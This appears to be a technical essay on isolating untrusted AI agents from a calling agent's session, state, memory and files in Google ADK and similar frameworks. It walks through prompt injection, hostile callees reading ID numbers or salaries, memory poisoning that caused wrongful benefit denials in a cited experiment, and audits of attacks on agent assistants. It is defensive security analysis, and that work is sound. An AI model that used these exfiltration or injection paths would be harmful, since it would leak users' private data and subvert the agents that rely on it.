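# Clean-room sandboxing of untrusted AI agents: isolating session, memory and context between caller and callee

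## What passes between a calling agent and the agent it calls

Clean-room sandboxing lets one AI agent use another that it has no reason to trust. The agent delegating the task (the caller) starts the other agent (the callee) with an empty conversation record and an empty memory. The caller sends only what the task needs, receives the answer, and then deletes the callee's record and memory. The common alternative is to let the callee work inside the caller's own conversation, where it can see some or all of what the user has said and stored. To compare the two, we need to know what an agent stores and how much of it reaches a language model on each call.

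### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a message and returns text. The language model behind it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the surrounding program stores the conversation and resends it with every new message. An agent can also act through tools, such as functions that search a database or send an email, which its developer describes to the model. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it and includes the result in the next model call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that companies already use agents that read files, call outside services and act on the results.

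One of those tools can be another agent. To the caller it looks like any other function, taking in text and returning text. But the callee has its own model, instructions and tools, and often its own storage. A different company may have written all of it and may also operate it.

In an invented example, an employee has spent several messages discussing her medical leave with a payroll assistant. The stored conversation now holds her nine-digit national ID number, her salary and everything she said about the leave. She then asks what a payment of 2,400 US dollars comes to in euros. The payroll assistant has no exchange rates, so it calls a currency agent that another company runs. That agent needs only the amount, the currency it is in and the currency wanted.

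### Four layers of stored and assembled text

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents, is a convenient example because it separates stored data from the text sent to the model. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes four layers: working context, session, memory and artifacts.

The context (called "working context" in ADK) is the text a model receives for one call. It contains the agent's instructions, selected parts of the conversation, tool results, sometimes material from memory, and the names of any relevant files. ADK builds a new one for each call and discards it afterwards.

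A session is the stored record of one conversation. Google's *Session* gives its parts as a chronological list of events, a set of state values, the time of the last update, and labels for the conversation, the application and the user. Besides what the user sees on the screen, the events include tool calls, tool results and errors, so once the payroll assistant has looked up a salary, the salary is in the session even if the assistant never tells the employee.

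A turn of conversation begins when the application creates a session or resumes an existing one. A component called the Runner fetches the session and gives the agent access to its events and state. The agent produces a response, the Runner appends it to the session as a new event, and the storage service updates the state from that event. The response then goes to the user. The application has to request deletion separately when nobody needs the conversation any more. If the session is stored in a database, it survives restarts until it is deleted.

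Session state consists of named values that agents and tools can read and write during the conversation. Google's *State* explains that a prefix on the name sets the value's scope. A value with no prefix, such as `salary`, belongs to one session. The prefix `user:` makes a value available in all of that user's sessions with the same application, and `app:` extends it to every user. A `temp:` value lasts only until the agent has finished answering the current message. To pass a value to the model, a developer writes `{salary}` in the agent's instructions, and ADK replaces it with the stored figure before the model call. The `output_key` setting saves an agent's final answer to state under a chosen name, without any special code.

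An application can add a finished conversation to a searchable memory store, which later agents can query through a tool or ADK can search automatically before the model runs. Google's *Memory* demonstrates this with two agents. A user tells the first that her favourite project is Project Alpha, and the program adds that session to memory. A second agent, in a new session, is then asked what her favourite project is and finds the answer by searching memory. This is the intended behaviour, but it shows that starting a new session does not isolate two agents that share a memory service.

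Artifacts are files and other large items that a separate service stores by name and version. The model normally sees only a name and a short summary until the agent loads the contents into the context. Google's *Artifacts* describes the same kind of scoping for files as for state values. A plain filename limits the file to one session, and a `user:` prefix makes it available to all of that user's sessions.

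In the payroll case the data might lie as follows.

| Layer | What the payroll assistant keeps there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions, recent messages, the name of a file | One model call |
| Session: events | Messages about medical leave, the result of the salary lookup | Until the application deletes the session |
| Session: state | National ID number, salary | The session, unless a prefix shortens or extends it |
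| Memory | Last year's questions about tax | Across sessions |
| Artifacts | A doctor's certificate as a PDF | The session, or across the user's sessions |

When the employee asks for her amount in euros, ADK runs these sources through a sequence of steps. One step adds the assistant's instructions, with state values filled in. Another drops partial events and technical noise, then converts the remaining events into the model's message format. The result may well contain the ID number, the salary and the medical conversation, because the payroll assistant's own work requires them. How much of this text reaches the currency agent is an open question.

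ADK lets the developer choose how much context to pass on, from the full working context to a single new prompt. Lin's reasons for passing on less are that long contexts are slow and expensive and that irrelevant material distracts the model. Those are good reasons, but a limit set to save money is not a security boundary, because the developer may later loosen it if the callee gives better answers with more history.

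Google's *Agent context* uses the word "context" for more than the model's prompt. It covers everything available to an agent and its tools while they run, including the session, the file and memory services, and the means of obtaining credentials. A developer can give a callee's model a one-line prompt and still hand the callee's code an object through which it can search memory or read state. ADK 2.0 reached general release for Python, Go and TypeScript between May and August 2026. Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* describes a new event field for Go and TypeScript, `isolationScope`, which restricts the agents that see an event in their prompt history. The field limits the text the model receives but does not restrict code that holds the session object.

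### Three harms

The most obvious harm is to confidentiality, because the callee receives information it should not have. If the payroll assistant forwards its whole conversation, the currency agent's operator receives an ID number, a salary and a medical history along with a simple conversion request. This can happen even when the conversion works properly, and the employee would see only a correct answer in euros.

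A callee compromises the caller's integrity when it changes what the caller does. If the callee returns a wrong figure, the payroll assistant may repeat it to the employee or put it in a payslip. A reply that contains an instruction is worse, such as an instruction to send the employee's file to an outside address before continuing. This is prompt injection, text in an agent's input that the model follows as if its user had written it. Ordinary ADK features can make prompt injection easier. If `output_key` saves a callee's reply in state and another agent's instructions include that value, the callee's words become part of those instructions.

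McKerchar uses the software developer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside. Such an agent is open to data theft because planted instructions run with the user's privileges and the user never sees them. The payroll assistant meets all three conditions as soon as it calls the currency agent. It holds the private data, the reply is untrusted content, and the next call to the outside can send the data out.

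Persistence means that one call affects later ones. A callee with access to the caller's state could save a value under a `user:` name, and that value would still be there in the employee's next session. Text that enters a shared memory can reappear months later in the context of an agent that had no part in the original call. Data can also persist on the callee's side. The currency agent's operator may keep every request, and a year of requests about the same person can reveal more than any single request.

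A measure against one of these harms may not prevent the others. Sending only the amount and the two currencies protects the ID number but leaves the assistant exposed to a poisoned reply. A strict check on replies does not limit what the currency agent's operator keeps.

### Hostile callees and under-tested ones

An untrusted callee may be hostile or under-tested. It is hostile if whoever controls it wants the employee's data or wants to steer the payroll assistant. It is under-tested if its developers wrote it in good faith but nobody has run it on enough cases to know how it fails.

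Suppose the under-tested agent and the hostile agent each receive the full payroll conversation. The under-tested agent looks for a number to convert and picks the salary, or treats the nine-digit ID as an amount of money. Lin reports this sort of confusion as a general problem when sub-agents inherit irrelevant history. The agent might also copy the conversation into a debugging log that its developers forget about. The hostile agent returns the correct amount in euros but also passes the ID to its operator.

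Testing works on ordinary faults. Developers can run the currency agent on thousands of conversions with known answers, measure how often it errs, and expect roughly the same error rate in use as long as the inputs are similar. Simple checks on the reply also help, because accidental errors are not chosen to avoid detection. A range check, for example, can catch a result that is ten times too large. However, a hostile callee can pass the same tests and misbehave on the one call where there is something to gain, and it can choose a false figure within the range the caller accepts. Protecting against a hostile callee therefore requires limits that it cannot alter, and the most dependable of these is never to send it the data.

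Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running agents on a developer's machine, includes an accident and an opportunistic attack in its threat model. In the accident, an agent asked to set up a GitHub login reads a file of stored credentials to save the user a step. The attack is a line planted in an incoming report that asks for cloud credentials. The setup is adequate for the accident, but the threat model excludes a targeted attacker who already knows that the project's files contain a secret, because the agent's own file-reading tool will bring that secret into the context.

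An honest agent can also end up acting for an attacker. A currency agent may fetch its rates from a web page where somebody has planted instructions, and it may follow them during that call. The payroll assistant has no way to notice, since it calls the same agent at the same address. When deciding what data the callee can access, it therefore seems sensible to assume it is hostile, which also covers the careless case. Isolation does not ensure accuracy, however. An honest agent with last month's exchange rates will return a wrong sum however thoroughly the caller isolates it, and only testing or a second source of rates will catch the error.

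### What "clean room" means

The term "clean room" has no settled definition for agents, and it already has other meanings. In clean-room reimplementation of software, one team studies an existing program and writes a specification, and a separate team writes new code from it to avoid copying the original. Companies cloned the BIOS (the built-in start-up software) of the IBM personal computer this way, according to Digital Law Online. A data clean room is a cloud service in which companies combine and analyse customer data under rules about use and export. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, warned in 2024 that such services often give both parties full access by default.

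Agent developers use the phrase "clean room" loosely. The informal guide *Sub Agents* applies it to a helper that starts without the main agent's conversation but typically inherits its system instructions, including project rules. In *Learn Claude Code*, a clean room is a place to read five files and return only the name of a testing framework, which keeps the files from cluttering the main conversation. *O17 — Agent Isolation* describes a fresh context that the program discards after use, and lists "Context Quarantine" and "Fresh Context Delegation" among its other names. These accounts focus mainly on keeping the caller's context short. For the payroll assistant, it also matters what the callee can see.

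A stricter definition is useful when the callee is untrusted. A clean-room call runs the callee with a new session and new memory, and discards both when the call ends. The request is everything the caller deliberately passes in, and the reply is everything the callee passes back. In the payroll case, the request would be the amount 2,400 and the currencies US dollars and euros, and the reply would be a number. The Project Alpha demonstration shows that the new memory is as necessary as the new session. The definition covers only what moves through the agent framework. If the callee's code runs on the caller's machine, it may also be able to read files or use the network. Blocking that access is the role of a process sandbox, which the operating system or hardware enforces.

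*Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of adding sub-agents to a company system, says that running some operations in sub-agents with less access could improve security, but doubts that the result is meaningfully better. It argues that separating the agent that fetches outside material from the one that reads internal data adds friction at most. This doubt is reasonable when the callee returns free text to a caller with full access, because the reply can carry instructions. It is less convincing when the callee receives three values and the caller accepts only a number back.

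## Shared-context sub-agents and what they inherit

An ordinary way to delegate in ADK is to let the callee work inside the caller's session as a shared-context sub-agent. A developer adds a specialist to another agent's list of sub-agents, and the specialist can then take over the conversation when its subject comes up. The payroll company could connect the currency agent this way if the supplier delivered it as a code package. The package would run inside the payroll application, but its rate lookup would still contact the supplier's server.

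### How a transfer works in ADK

Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* describes the mechanism. In the payroll case it would run as follows.

1. The employee asks what 2,400 US dollars comes to in euros. The payroll assistant's model has a short description of each sub-agent, and the currency agent's description fits the question.
2. The model outputs a function call, `transfer_to_agent(agent_name='currency_agent')`.
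3. A component called AutoFlow intercepts the call and finds the agent with that name in the application's tree of agents.
4. AutoFlow updates the invocation context, an object that gives agents access to the session while they answer the current message. Execution switches to the currency agent.
5. The currency agent answers the employee. It keeps control of the conversation until its own model outputs a transfer back.

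The function call's only argument is the name of the target. The call doesn't include the amount or the currencies, so the currency agent has to find its task in the shared conversation history.

The currency agent receives the same invocation context as the payroll assistant, and therefore the same session and state. This includes short-lived `temp:` values, which are still available because the transfer takes place while ADK is handling the current message. If the salary lookup saved a full payroll record under `temp:raw_api_response`, the currency agent could read it. Google recommends shared temporary state for passing data between agents within a turn.

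### Hiding the history

The `include_contents` setting on a sub-agent controls how much of the conversation its model receives. According to Lin, ADK passes on the caller's full working context when the setting is `default`.

ADK also rewrites part of that history. Messages to a language model are labelled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and these labels do not distinguish between assistants. If the payroll assistant's earlier replies arrived under the "assistant" label, the currency agent's model would treat them as its own. ADK can therefore present them as background, with a tag such as "[For context]" and the name of the agent that wrote them. It also marks or summarises the other agent's tool calls so that the new agent does not treat them as its own. Lin presents this as a way to avoid confusion, but it does little for confidentiality because a salary in an earlier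 reply remains in the relabelled text.

According to Lin, the `none` setting gives the sub-agent a new prompt and no prior history. Google's *IncludeContents* specifies that the setting affects only the conversation part of the model request. The agent keeps its instructions and tools, and if those instructions contain `{salary}`, ADK still inserts the salary.

Some earlier output can also reach the next agent. The forum thread *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output* describes a pipeline in ADK 1.16.0 in which one agent summarises an article and another translates the summary. Setting `include_contents` to `none` on the translator removed the user's original message, but the summariser's entire output still arrived, introduced by "[summarizer_agent] said:". According to the thread, the ADK team considers this intentional and closed an issue about it as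 not planned. The workaround is a function that empties the conversation just before each model call.

The definition of the current turn probably explains this. Docs.rs' *IncludeContents*, which documents a Rust version, defines `none` as the latest user input plus any agent events that follow it. Under that definition, the currency agent's model would receive a salary lookup that the payroll assistant made just before the transfer, but not the conversation about medical leave from ten minutes earlier.

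### State remains shared

Even if a sub-agent receives an empty history, its tools can still access the session state through an object called `ToolContext`, according to Google Cloud. The currency agent's rate lookup could use this object to read the employee's national ID number and send it with the request for exchange rates. The number would never appear in a prompt, so a developer who inspected every prompt would miss the leak.

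Agents that run in parallel have the same problem. ADK's `ParallelAgent` starts several sub-agents at once and gives each a separate branch label, which can help keep their histories apart, but they all read and write the same `session.state`. Saboo (2025), in *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK*, advises developers to have each agent write to its own key, because otherwise two agents may overwrite each other's results. This convention prevents accidents among cooperative agents but does not stop a hostile agent from writing to another agent's key.

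ADK 2.0 offers more restricted sub-agents. Google's *Build collaborative agent teams* lists three modes. In "chat" mode, the default, the sub-agent talks freely with the user and returns control by an explicit transfer. In "task" mode, it can ask the user for clarification, and control returns automatically when it finishes. A "single-turn" agent cannot talk to the user, which would suit a currency conversion. Task and single-turn agents work in what Google calls an "isolated session branch". As Google describes it, this isolation limits which events ADK uses to build the model's prompt, much as the `isolationScope` field limits what the model reads. Google does not promise these agents a separate state.

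### Handoffs in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK, another toolkit for building agents, has a similar mechanism called a "handoff". Each possible handoff appears to the model as a tool, such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the new agent in effect takes over the conversation and receives its full history. The developer can also require the model to supply data with the handoff, such as a reason for escalating a complaint. By default, this data accompanies the history rather than replacing it.

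To pass on less, the developer writes an `input_filter`, a function that receives the history and returns the version the next agent will see. The SDK includes some ready-made filters, such as `remove_all_tools`, which deletes tool calls from the history. In the payroll case, this would remove the salary lookup but leave the employee's own messages about her medical leave and any reply in which the assistant had repeated her salary. With this kind of filter, the developer has to anticipate every sort of sensitive text, and anything they overlook reaches the next agent.

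According to OpenAI's reference for the setting, a filter can give the next agent a reduced set of items while leaving the session history intact. This is convenient for debugging, but it means the full record exists alongside the filtered view, much as it does in ADK.

Defaults can also change between versions. According to the release notes *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, version 0.6.0 turned on "nested" handoffs by default, which fold the earlier transcript into a single message, and version 0.7.0 turned them off. If a team relied on the default, upgrading would have changed what its agents received.

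### What the currency agent can read and write

Suppose the payroll company installs the currency agent as an ADK sub-agent in the default chat mode. The table separates what reaches the agent's model from what its code can do, assuming the supplier wrote both the agent and its tools.

| Payroll data | Model, history on `default` | Model, history on `none` | The agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages about medical leave | Receives them | Does not receive them | Can read them through the session object |
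| Salary lookup | Receives the result, perhaps summarised | May receive it if the lookup was in the current turn | Can read it through the session object |
| National ID number in state | Receives it if the instructions name the value | Same | Can read and change it |
| `temp:` values | Receives them if the instructions name them | Same | Can read and change them during the current message |
| `user:` and `app:` values | Receives them if the instructions name them | Same | Can read them, and change them for later sessions |

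Switching from `default` to `none` affects only the first two rows, and in those rows it affects only the model. Write access may be the more serious problem, because code that can write to state can also choose the prefix. A false value saved under an `app:` name would be available in every employee's sessions.

The currency agent can also add to the conversation record, because its replies become events in the shared session. The payroll assistant reads these events when it resumes. Google notes that some developers using ADK 1.x appended events to the session directly from their own code, and tells them not to do this in ADK 2.0 because it interferes with the workflow engine. In Google's sample code, each custom agent fills in the author's name on its own events, so a dishonest agent might be able to put the payroll assistant's name on an event.

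A sub-agent that controls the conversation poses a further risk, which the table leaves out. A currency agent in chat mode can ask the employee to confirm her bank details. She has been talking to her employer's payroll assistant, so she has little reason to refuse unless the application shows that the agent has changed. The currency agent's model can also transfer the conversation to the parent agent or to a sibling, such as an agent that arranges payments, unless the developer has disabled those routes.

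### Why developers share context

Sharing context is often sensible among agents that one team has written and trusts. A customer-support application, for example, may have separate agents for order status and refunds. If the refund agent can see the conversation, the customer does not have to repeat the order number or the complaint. The agent can also understand follow-up questions that depend on earlier messages, such as "and what about the other one?" Withholding the history can also make answers less accurate.

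Shared state also makes pipelines simple to build. In one of Saboo's examples, an agent extracts the text of a PDF and saves it to state as `raw_text`. A second agent, whose instructions include `{raw_text}`, saves the structured data it finds for a third agent to summarise. The developer names the values and writes no code to pass them between agents. In another example, one agent drafts a database query and another criticises it, each reading what the other has saved, until the query passes. This design is meant to let one agent influence another's instructions.

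None of this gives the payroll company much reason to share its session with an outside supplier just to convert currency. OpenAI recommends a handoff when the specialist should take over the conversation and write the final response, and calling the specialist as a tool when the lead agent should stay in control. The payroll assistant should therefore keep the conversation under that advice, even if security were not a concern.

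### Two audits of agent software

Two studies from 2026 examined what separation existing agent software provides. Neither included ADK, so they indicate how common the problem is elsewhere.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) rates four open-source assistants against nine protections familiar from operating systems. The assistants run on a user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. Each was the most popular GitHub project in its category: OpenClaw as the general-purpose original, IronClaw for security, Nanobot for minimal code, and NemoClaw as a protective wrapper around OpenClaw. All four received the lowest rating for process isolation, which prevents one running program from reading another's memory. Tools that run one after another leave their results in the same model context, and the paper reports "no deliberate isolation policy".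 Some separation occurs by accident when an assistant summarises a long conversation.

The researchers also tried 16 attacks, using recommended default settings wherever possible and restoring a clean virtual machine before each test. One user could extract data from another user's session on all four assistants. On OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, a malicious extension could read another extension's private log and write directly to the assistant's memory. Those two tests did not apply to IronClaw. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests.

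Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so their results show which attacks are possible, not how often they would succeed. Most tests used a single open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, but the attempt to steal another user's data failed with GPT-5.5 within their token budget. The attacks crossed boundaries between users and between extensions, which are not quite the same as the boundary between a caller and a callee, but the missing protection is similar. One remedy the researchers suggest is to run each extension in a fresh context with narrowly defined permissions.

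In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three frameworks for building agents. Two raters used documentation, source code and published studies to score each framework on six principles, such as limiting which tools an agent may use, checking what it writes to memory, and authenticating messages between agents. The scores recorded whether a framework provided each safeguard by default, only if the developer configured it, or not at all. The raters agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a third rater joined the discussion of disputed scores.

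No framework provided any of the six safeguards by default. Of the 18 framework-safeguard combinations, ten required configuration and eight were absent. None of the frameworks checked writes to memory, though this is less damaging for the OpenAI SDK, which had no built-in memory layer. The audit mainly covers integrity and whether anything checks the text that agents pass along and store. It did not score whether one agent's context is kept separate from another's.

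The same researchers built a simulated welfare-benefits agent on LangChain to test the effect of a single bad write. After the agent had processed some of its 40 claims, they inserted a false policy note instructing it to deny applicants from one region with incomes below $30,000. With a small Qwen model, average accuracy over three runs fell from 91% to 56%, and the agent wrongly denied every eligible applicant from that region whose claim came after the note. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o were just as susceptible on the targeted claims. With GPT-4o-mini and a more complicated eligibility rule, wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%, but an administrator watching overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem because it fell only from 92.5% to 90%.

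A filter that rejected suspicious notes before they entered memory eliminated the effect under the simple rule and reduced it to 17% of targeted decisions for GPT-4o-mini under the complicated one. The filter matches text patterns, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could evade it. They inserted the false note themselves, so the experiment measures the damage from a false note but doesn't show how an attacker would get one into memory. A shared-context currency agent could do so by saving a sentence about employees on medical leave in a state value that the payroll assistant's instructions include.

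## How a clean-room call works, step by step

The payroll assistant can keep control of the conversation and call the currency agent the way it calls a database search. ADK's `AgentTool` class supports this by presenting an agent to the caller's model as another function. The callee gets its own session, which makes this much closer to a clean-room call than a transfer is. By default, though, the callee also gets a copy of the caller's state and can use several of the caller's services.

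### One call through AgentTool

Suppose the payroll company installs the supplier's package, wraps the currency agent in `AgentTool` and adds it to the assistant's list of tools. In the Python version, the employee's question triggers these steps.

1. ADK describes the currency agent to the payroll assistant's model as a function. The function's name and description come from the currency agent itself. Unless that agent defines its own input fields, the function takes a single piece of text called `request`.
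2. The assistant's model outputs a function call, such as `currency_agent(request="Convert 2400 USD to EUR")`.
3. `AgentTool` creates a new Runner. It gives the Runner a new session service and a new memory service, both of which keep their data in the program's working memory and not in a database.
4. `AgentTool` creates a session there, copies the caller's state values into it, and passes the request to the currency agent as a user message.
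5. The currency agent runs. It may call its model and its tools several times, and the Runner records these events in the new session.
6. `AgentTool` takes the last content the currency agent produced and returns it as the result of the function call. It also forwards changes to state and artifacts to the caller.
7. ADK adds the result to the payroll assistant's session, and the assistant's model uses it to answer the employee.
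8. The program drops the temporary Runner along with its session and memory.

In simplified pseudocode, the part inside `AgentTool` looks like this:

```
def run_agent_tool(callee, request, caller):
    runner = Runner(
        app_name    = caller.app_name,
        agent       = callee,
        sessions    = new InMemorySessionService(),
        memory      = new InMemoryMemoryService(),
        artifacts   = ForwardingArtifactService(caller),
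        credentials = caller.credential_service,
        plugins     = caller.plugins)

    session = runner.create_session(state = copy(caller.state))

    for event in runner.run(session, request):
        caller.state.update(event.state_changes)
        if event.content:
            reply = event.content

    return text_of(reply)
```

Google describes the call as synchronous, meaning the payroll assistant waits for the currency agent to finish. The currency agent never takes over the conversation, as it would after a transfer, so it has no direct way to ask the employee for her bank details.

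Until version 1.13.0 of the Python package, `AgentTool` returned whatever content the callee's final event held. This could lose an answer, because a final event can lack text, for example if it only records a change of state. Google (2025) changed `AgentTool` to return the last content the callee produced, which may come from an earlier event.

In the first step, the supplier can influence the payroll assistant before any call takes place. The assistant's model reads the supplier's description of the currency agent when choosing a tool. The supplier can also define the input fields. According to *AgentTool*, ADK's reference page for the Kotlin version, the callee's input schema determines the function's parameters. A supplier could add an `employee_id` field and describe it as necessary for the correct rate, and the assistant's model might well fill it in.

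### What crosses the boundary by default

By default, the callee receives none of the earlier conversation. *feat(tools): add propagate_conversation_history option to AgentTool*, a June 2026 proposal by the developer GiulioCMSanto to make history available on request, includes a test confirming this default. The currency agent's session therefore contains neither the employee's messages about her medical leave nor the salary lookup.

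Memory is separate too. If the currency agent searches its memory service, it searches an empty store, so the Project Alpha demonstration would fail here. The agent also can't use this service to carry information from one call to the next. In the GitHub discussion *AgentTool do not persist memory*, a user raised this lack of persistence and was told that it is "by design" and that anyone who needs persistence can use a sub-agent instead.

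`AgentTool` does pass the caller's state to the callee. In the forum thread *How to pass user_id from root_agent to AgentTool*, a developer had an expense agent that looked up the user's ID in its session and fetched that person's expenses. The lookup stopped working once the developer wrapped the agent in `AgentTool`. Another developer explained that `AgentTool` creates a new session with a placeholder user and transfers only the state, and suggested storing the ID in the state. The first developer tried this and it worked.

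Copying the state solved a problem for the expense team, but at the payroll company it gives the currency agent the national ID number and the salary. The currency agent's code can read both directly, and its model can also receive them if the supplier puts placeholders such as `{salary}` in the agent's instructions. The call looks harmless in the payroll assistant's record, where the request contains only an amount and two currencies.

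According to Google, `AgentTool` also forwards any state changes back to the caller's context. So a value that the currency agent saves under a `user:` name can outlast the temporary session, and a default call exposes the caller's instructions to planted text as much as a shared-context sub-agent does.

The TypeScript version may behave differently. One developer reported that an agent saved its result to state when it ran alone, but that the result never reached the parent's state when the agent ran through `AgentTool`. Google's documentation describes the mechanism the same way for Python, TypeScript, Go and Java, so either that description is too general or the TypeScript code had a fault. A team can't rely on this behavior to protect the parent's state, since a later release could change the code to match the documentation.

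#### Files

Google's description says artifact changes go back to the caller, but the callee can also read the caller's files. `AgentTool` gives it a `ForwardingArtifactService`, which has no storage of its own and passes each operation to the caller's artifact service. In *test(tools): add coverage for ForwardingArtifactService*, the developer nuthalapativarun lists saving, loading, listing and deleting among these operations. The currency agent's code could therefore list the employee's files and open, replace or delete the doctor's certificate.

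The callee's model sees the certificate's contents only if the agent calls a tool named `load_artifacts`. This keeps irrelevant files from distracting an honest agent, but the supplier can still read the certificate by adding the tool to its own agent or loading the file in code.

According to nuthalapativarun, this forwarding service had no unit tests in June 2026. The proposed tests check that it forwards operations correctly. They treat the callee's ability to delete a caller's file as intended behaviour.

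The forwarding service causes a less obvious problem when the callee's code runs in the same program as the caller, because the service has to hold a reference to the caller's `ToolContext` to forward an operation. Python doesn't prevent code from inspecting the objects it receives, so hostile code in the currency agent could probably follow that reference to the original session and read the conversation that `AgentTool` left out of the new one.

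#### Credentials and user identity

The Python code passes the caller's credential service to the callee's Runner. Tools use this service to store and retrieve login credentials, such as a token for the salary database. The currency agent's tools can therefore send requests to the same service as the payroll assistant's tools.

Whether such a request succeeds depends on how the service stores its credentials. The callee runs under the caller's application name, so a service that stores tokens by application and user would have the correct application, but it might not have the correct user. In 2025, the contributor akshaypachpute-1998 found in *fix-issue 2407* that `AgentTool` created every session for a fixed user called `tmp_user`, and proposed using the caller's real user ID.

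The placeholder was a nuisance to developers such as the one with the expense agent. It also happened to hide the employee's identity, and it may have kept the callee from finding her tokens. A release with the proposed fix would remove both effects. A security review should therefore check the installed version of the code, because what looks like a simple bug fix can give the callee access to more.

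#### Plugins and search metadata

A plugin is code that an application attaches to every agent it runs, for example to keep a log or block forbidden requests. `AgentTool` passes the caller's plugins to the callee by default in both Python and Kotlin. Developers can turn this off with `include_plugins=False` in Python or `includePlugins` in Kotlin. In ADK's Python tests, a plugin that counts agents as they start counts both the caller and the callee by default, but only the caller when the setting is off.

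The effect on security depends on the plugin. A logging plugin gives the payroll company a useful record of what the currency agent did. A plugin that adds the employee's name and department to every prompt would also add them to the currency agent's prompts. The Python test also shows that the caller and callee share a single plugin object, so the callee's code may be able to access anything the object stored during the payroll conversation.

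`AgentTool` can also return grounding metadata, which records the web sources behind a search-based answer. Google added this option to the Python library in version 1.29.0. In Kotlin it is off by default, and turning it on would give the callee a way besides its reply to send text to the caller.

### Single-turn agents in ADK 2.0

Single-turn agents in ADK 2.0 are another way to present an agent as a tool. To the caller's model, calling one looks much like an `AgentTool` call, but the Python version uses a separate class, `_SingleTurnAgentTool`. GiulioCMSanto left that class out of the proposal to pass on conversation history because it already runs the agent inside the parent's context.

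Agents that run this way can interfere with one another, as a bug report from users of ADK's workflow feature shows. When several tool-using agents ran at the same time, the program sometimes crashed because ADK could not find the function call that matched a tool's result. According to the report, this happened because ADK builds each agent's prompt from a session that all the agents add events to. All of these agents had their history setting forced to `none`, which hid the earlier conversation from their models but did not give them separate sessions.

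In Kotlin, the choice of mode can also affect `AgentTool`. According to ADK's reference page, the wrapped agent can't be a single-turn or task agent. But if an agent beneath it has a mode, the whole group runs as part of a workflow instead of using the older procedure. A supplier could set such a mode inside its own package, so the payroll company needs to check how each new version runs, not only how its own code calls the package.

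### Agents as tools in other products

Several other frameworks let one agent call another as a tool. Nearly all give the callee a shorter history, but they differ in what else the callee shares with the caller and how long its own records last.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an agent called as a tool receives input written for that call, whereas a handoff passes on the conversation. The SDK still gives the called agent's run the application's context object, which can hold user details and database connections for tools. If a payroll company kept an employee's record in this object, it would share the record with the currency agent's code, even though no model would receive it.

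Eino, an open-source Go framework, makes a similar separation. CloudWeGo's *Agent Collaboration* explains that a sub-agent called as a tool receives an independent task description and does not inherit the parent's full history. But all agents in a run share a set of named values called `SessionValues`. This resembles ADK's copied state, except that the agents work with the same values throughout.

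Subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, start with their own context window but normally work on the same project files as the caller. A subagent that can read the whole project can usually find the project's secrets without seeing the conversation.

Some products keep the callee's record so that someone can return to it. Cloudflare's *Agents as tools* describes a callee with its own storage, messages and tools, and a web address where a user can inspect its work. The caller keeps a list of runs so that an application can replay them after a page refresh and clean them up later. By default, the callee can't use tools that the user's browser provides. This design clearly separates the caller from the callee, but it keeps the callee's record, which a clean-room call must discard.

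AgentScope, another agent framework, can restore an earlier session when the caller supplies its identifier. Microsoft Agent Framework lets a .NET developer attach an existing session to an agent used as a tool. Both features help when a task needs several exchanges, such as long research. But a restored session would also let the supplier's currency agent connect today's request with last month's.

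#### Three Rust libraries

Developers have written several versions of ADK in Rust, and three of them show that the name `AgentTool` is a poor guide to what the callee shares with its caller. In *adk-rs 0.6.0*, the tool gives the callee the caller's session and user ID, as well as its session, artifact, memory and credential services. According to a comment in the source code, the callee shares the services and the session with its parent. The only important new items are an identifier for the call and the request. For the payroll company, this would be close to installing a shared-context sub-agent, even though the code that calls it looks like ADK's.

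ADK's Python version returns only the callee's last content, whereas *adk-rs* joins the text of every event the callee produces in its reply. If the currency agent writes "I will look up the rate" before it gives the amount, the *adk-rs* caller receives both. *adk-rs* also returns the text of any error message, so a callee can pass text to the caller by failing.

*agent_tool.rs*, part of the `rs_adk` library, describes the callee's context as "isolated" because the callee has no live WebSocket, the network connection that the calling agent uses for real-time conversation. The word is accurate about connections, but state changes still go back to the caller, so it would mislead a developer who is concerned with data.

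ADK-Rust makes the choice explicit. According to *Crate adk_tool*, one setting controls which session data the library copies to the callee, another controls how the callee's state changes merge into the caller's, and a third determines how the tool reports failures. This is a better basis for a security review because a reviewer can find the decisions in the configuration. Some configurations are still unsafe, so the payroll company would have to select the restrictive options.

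### A strict version

ADK's defaults make sense for a team that calls its own agents. Copying state saves the developer from listing inputs, and forwarding files lets a specialist work on a document. With an untrusted callee, copying state or forwarding files needs a specific reason, and there is almost no reason to do either for the currency agent.

A strict version for the payroll company could look like this:

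```
ALLOWED_STATE = []      # the currency agent needs none

def convert_in_clean_room(amount, source, target, caller):
    request = ConversionRequest(amount, source, target)

    runner = Runner(
        app_name    = "currency-call",
        agent       = new_currency_agent(),
        sessions    = new InMemorySessionService(),
        memory      = new InMemoryMemoryService(),
        artifacts   = new InMemoryArtifactService(),
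        credentials = service_with_only(exchange_rate_key),
        plugins     = [])

    try:
        session = runner.create_session(
            user_id = random_id(),
            state   = copy_only(caller.state, ALLOWED_STATE))
        reply = last_content(runner.run(session, request, limits))
        return ConversionReply.parse(reply)
    except any error:
        return CONVERSION_FAILED
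    finally:
        delete session and close runner
```

The payroll company writes this function and its description, so the supplier can't add an `employee_id` field or use the description to address the assistant's model. The request contains only a number and two currency codes from a fixed list. It has no free-text field because the assistant's model could include part of the conversation in one, even by accident.

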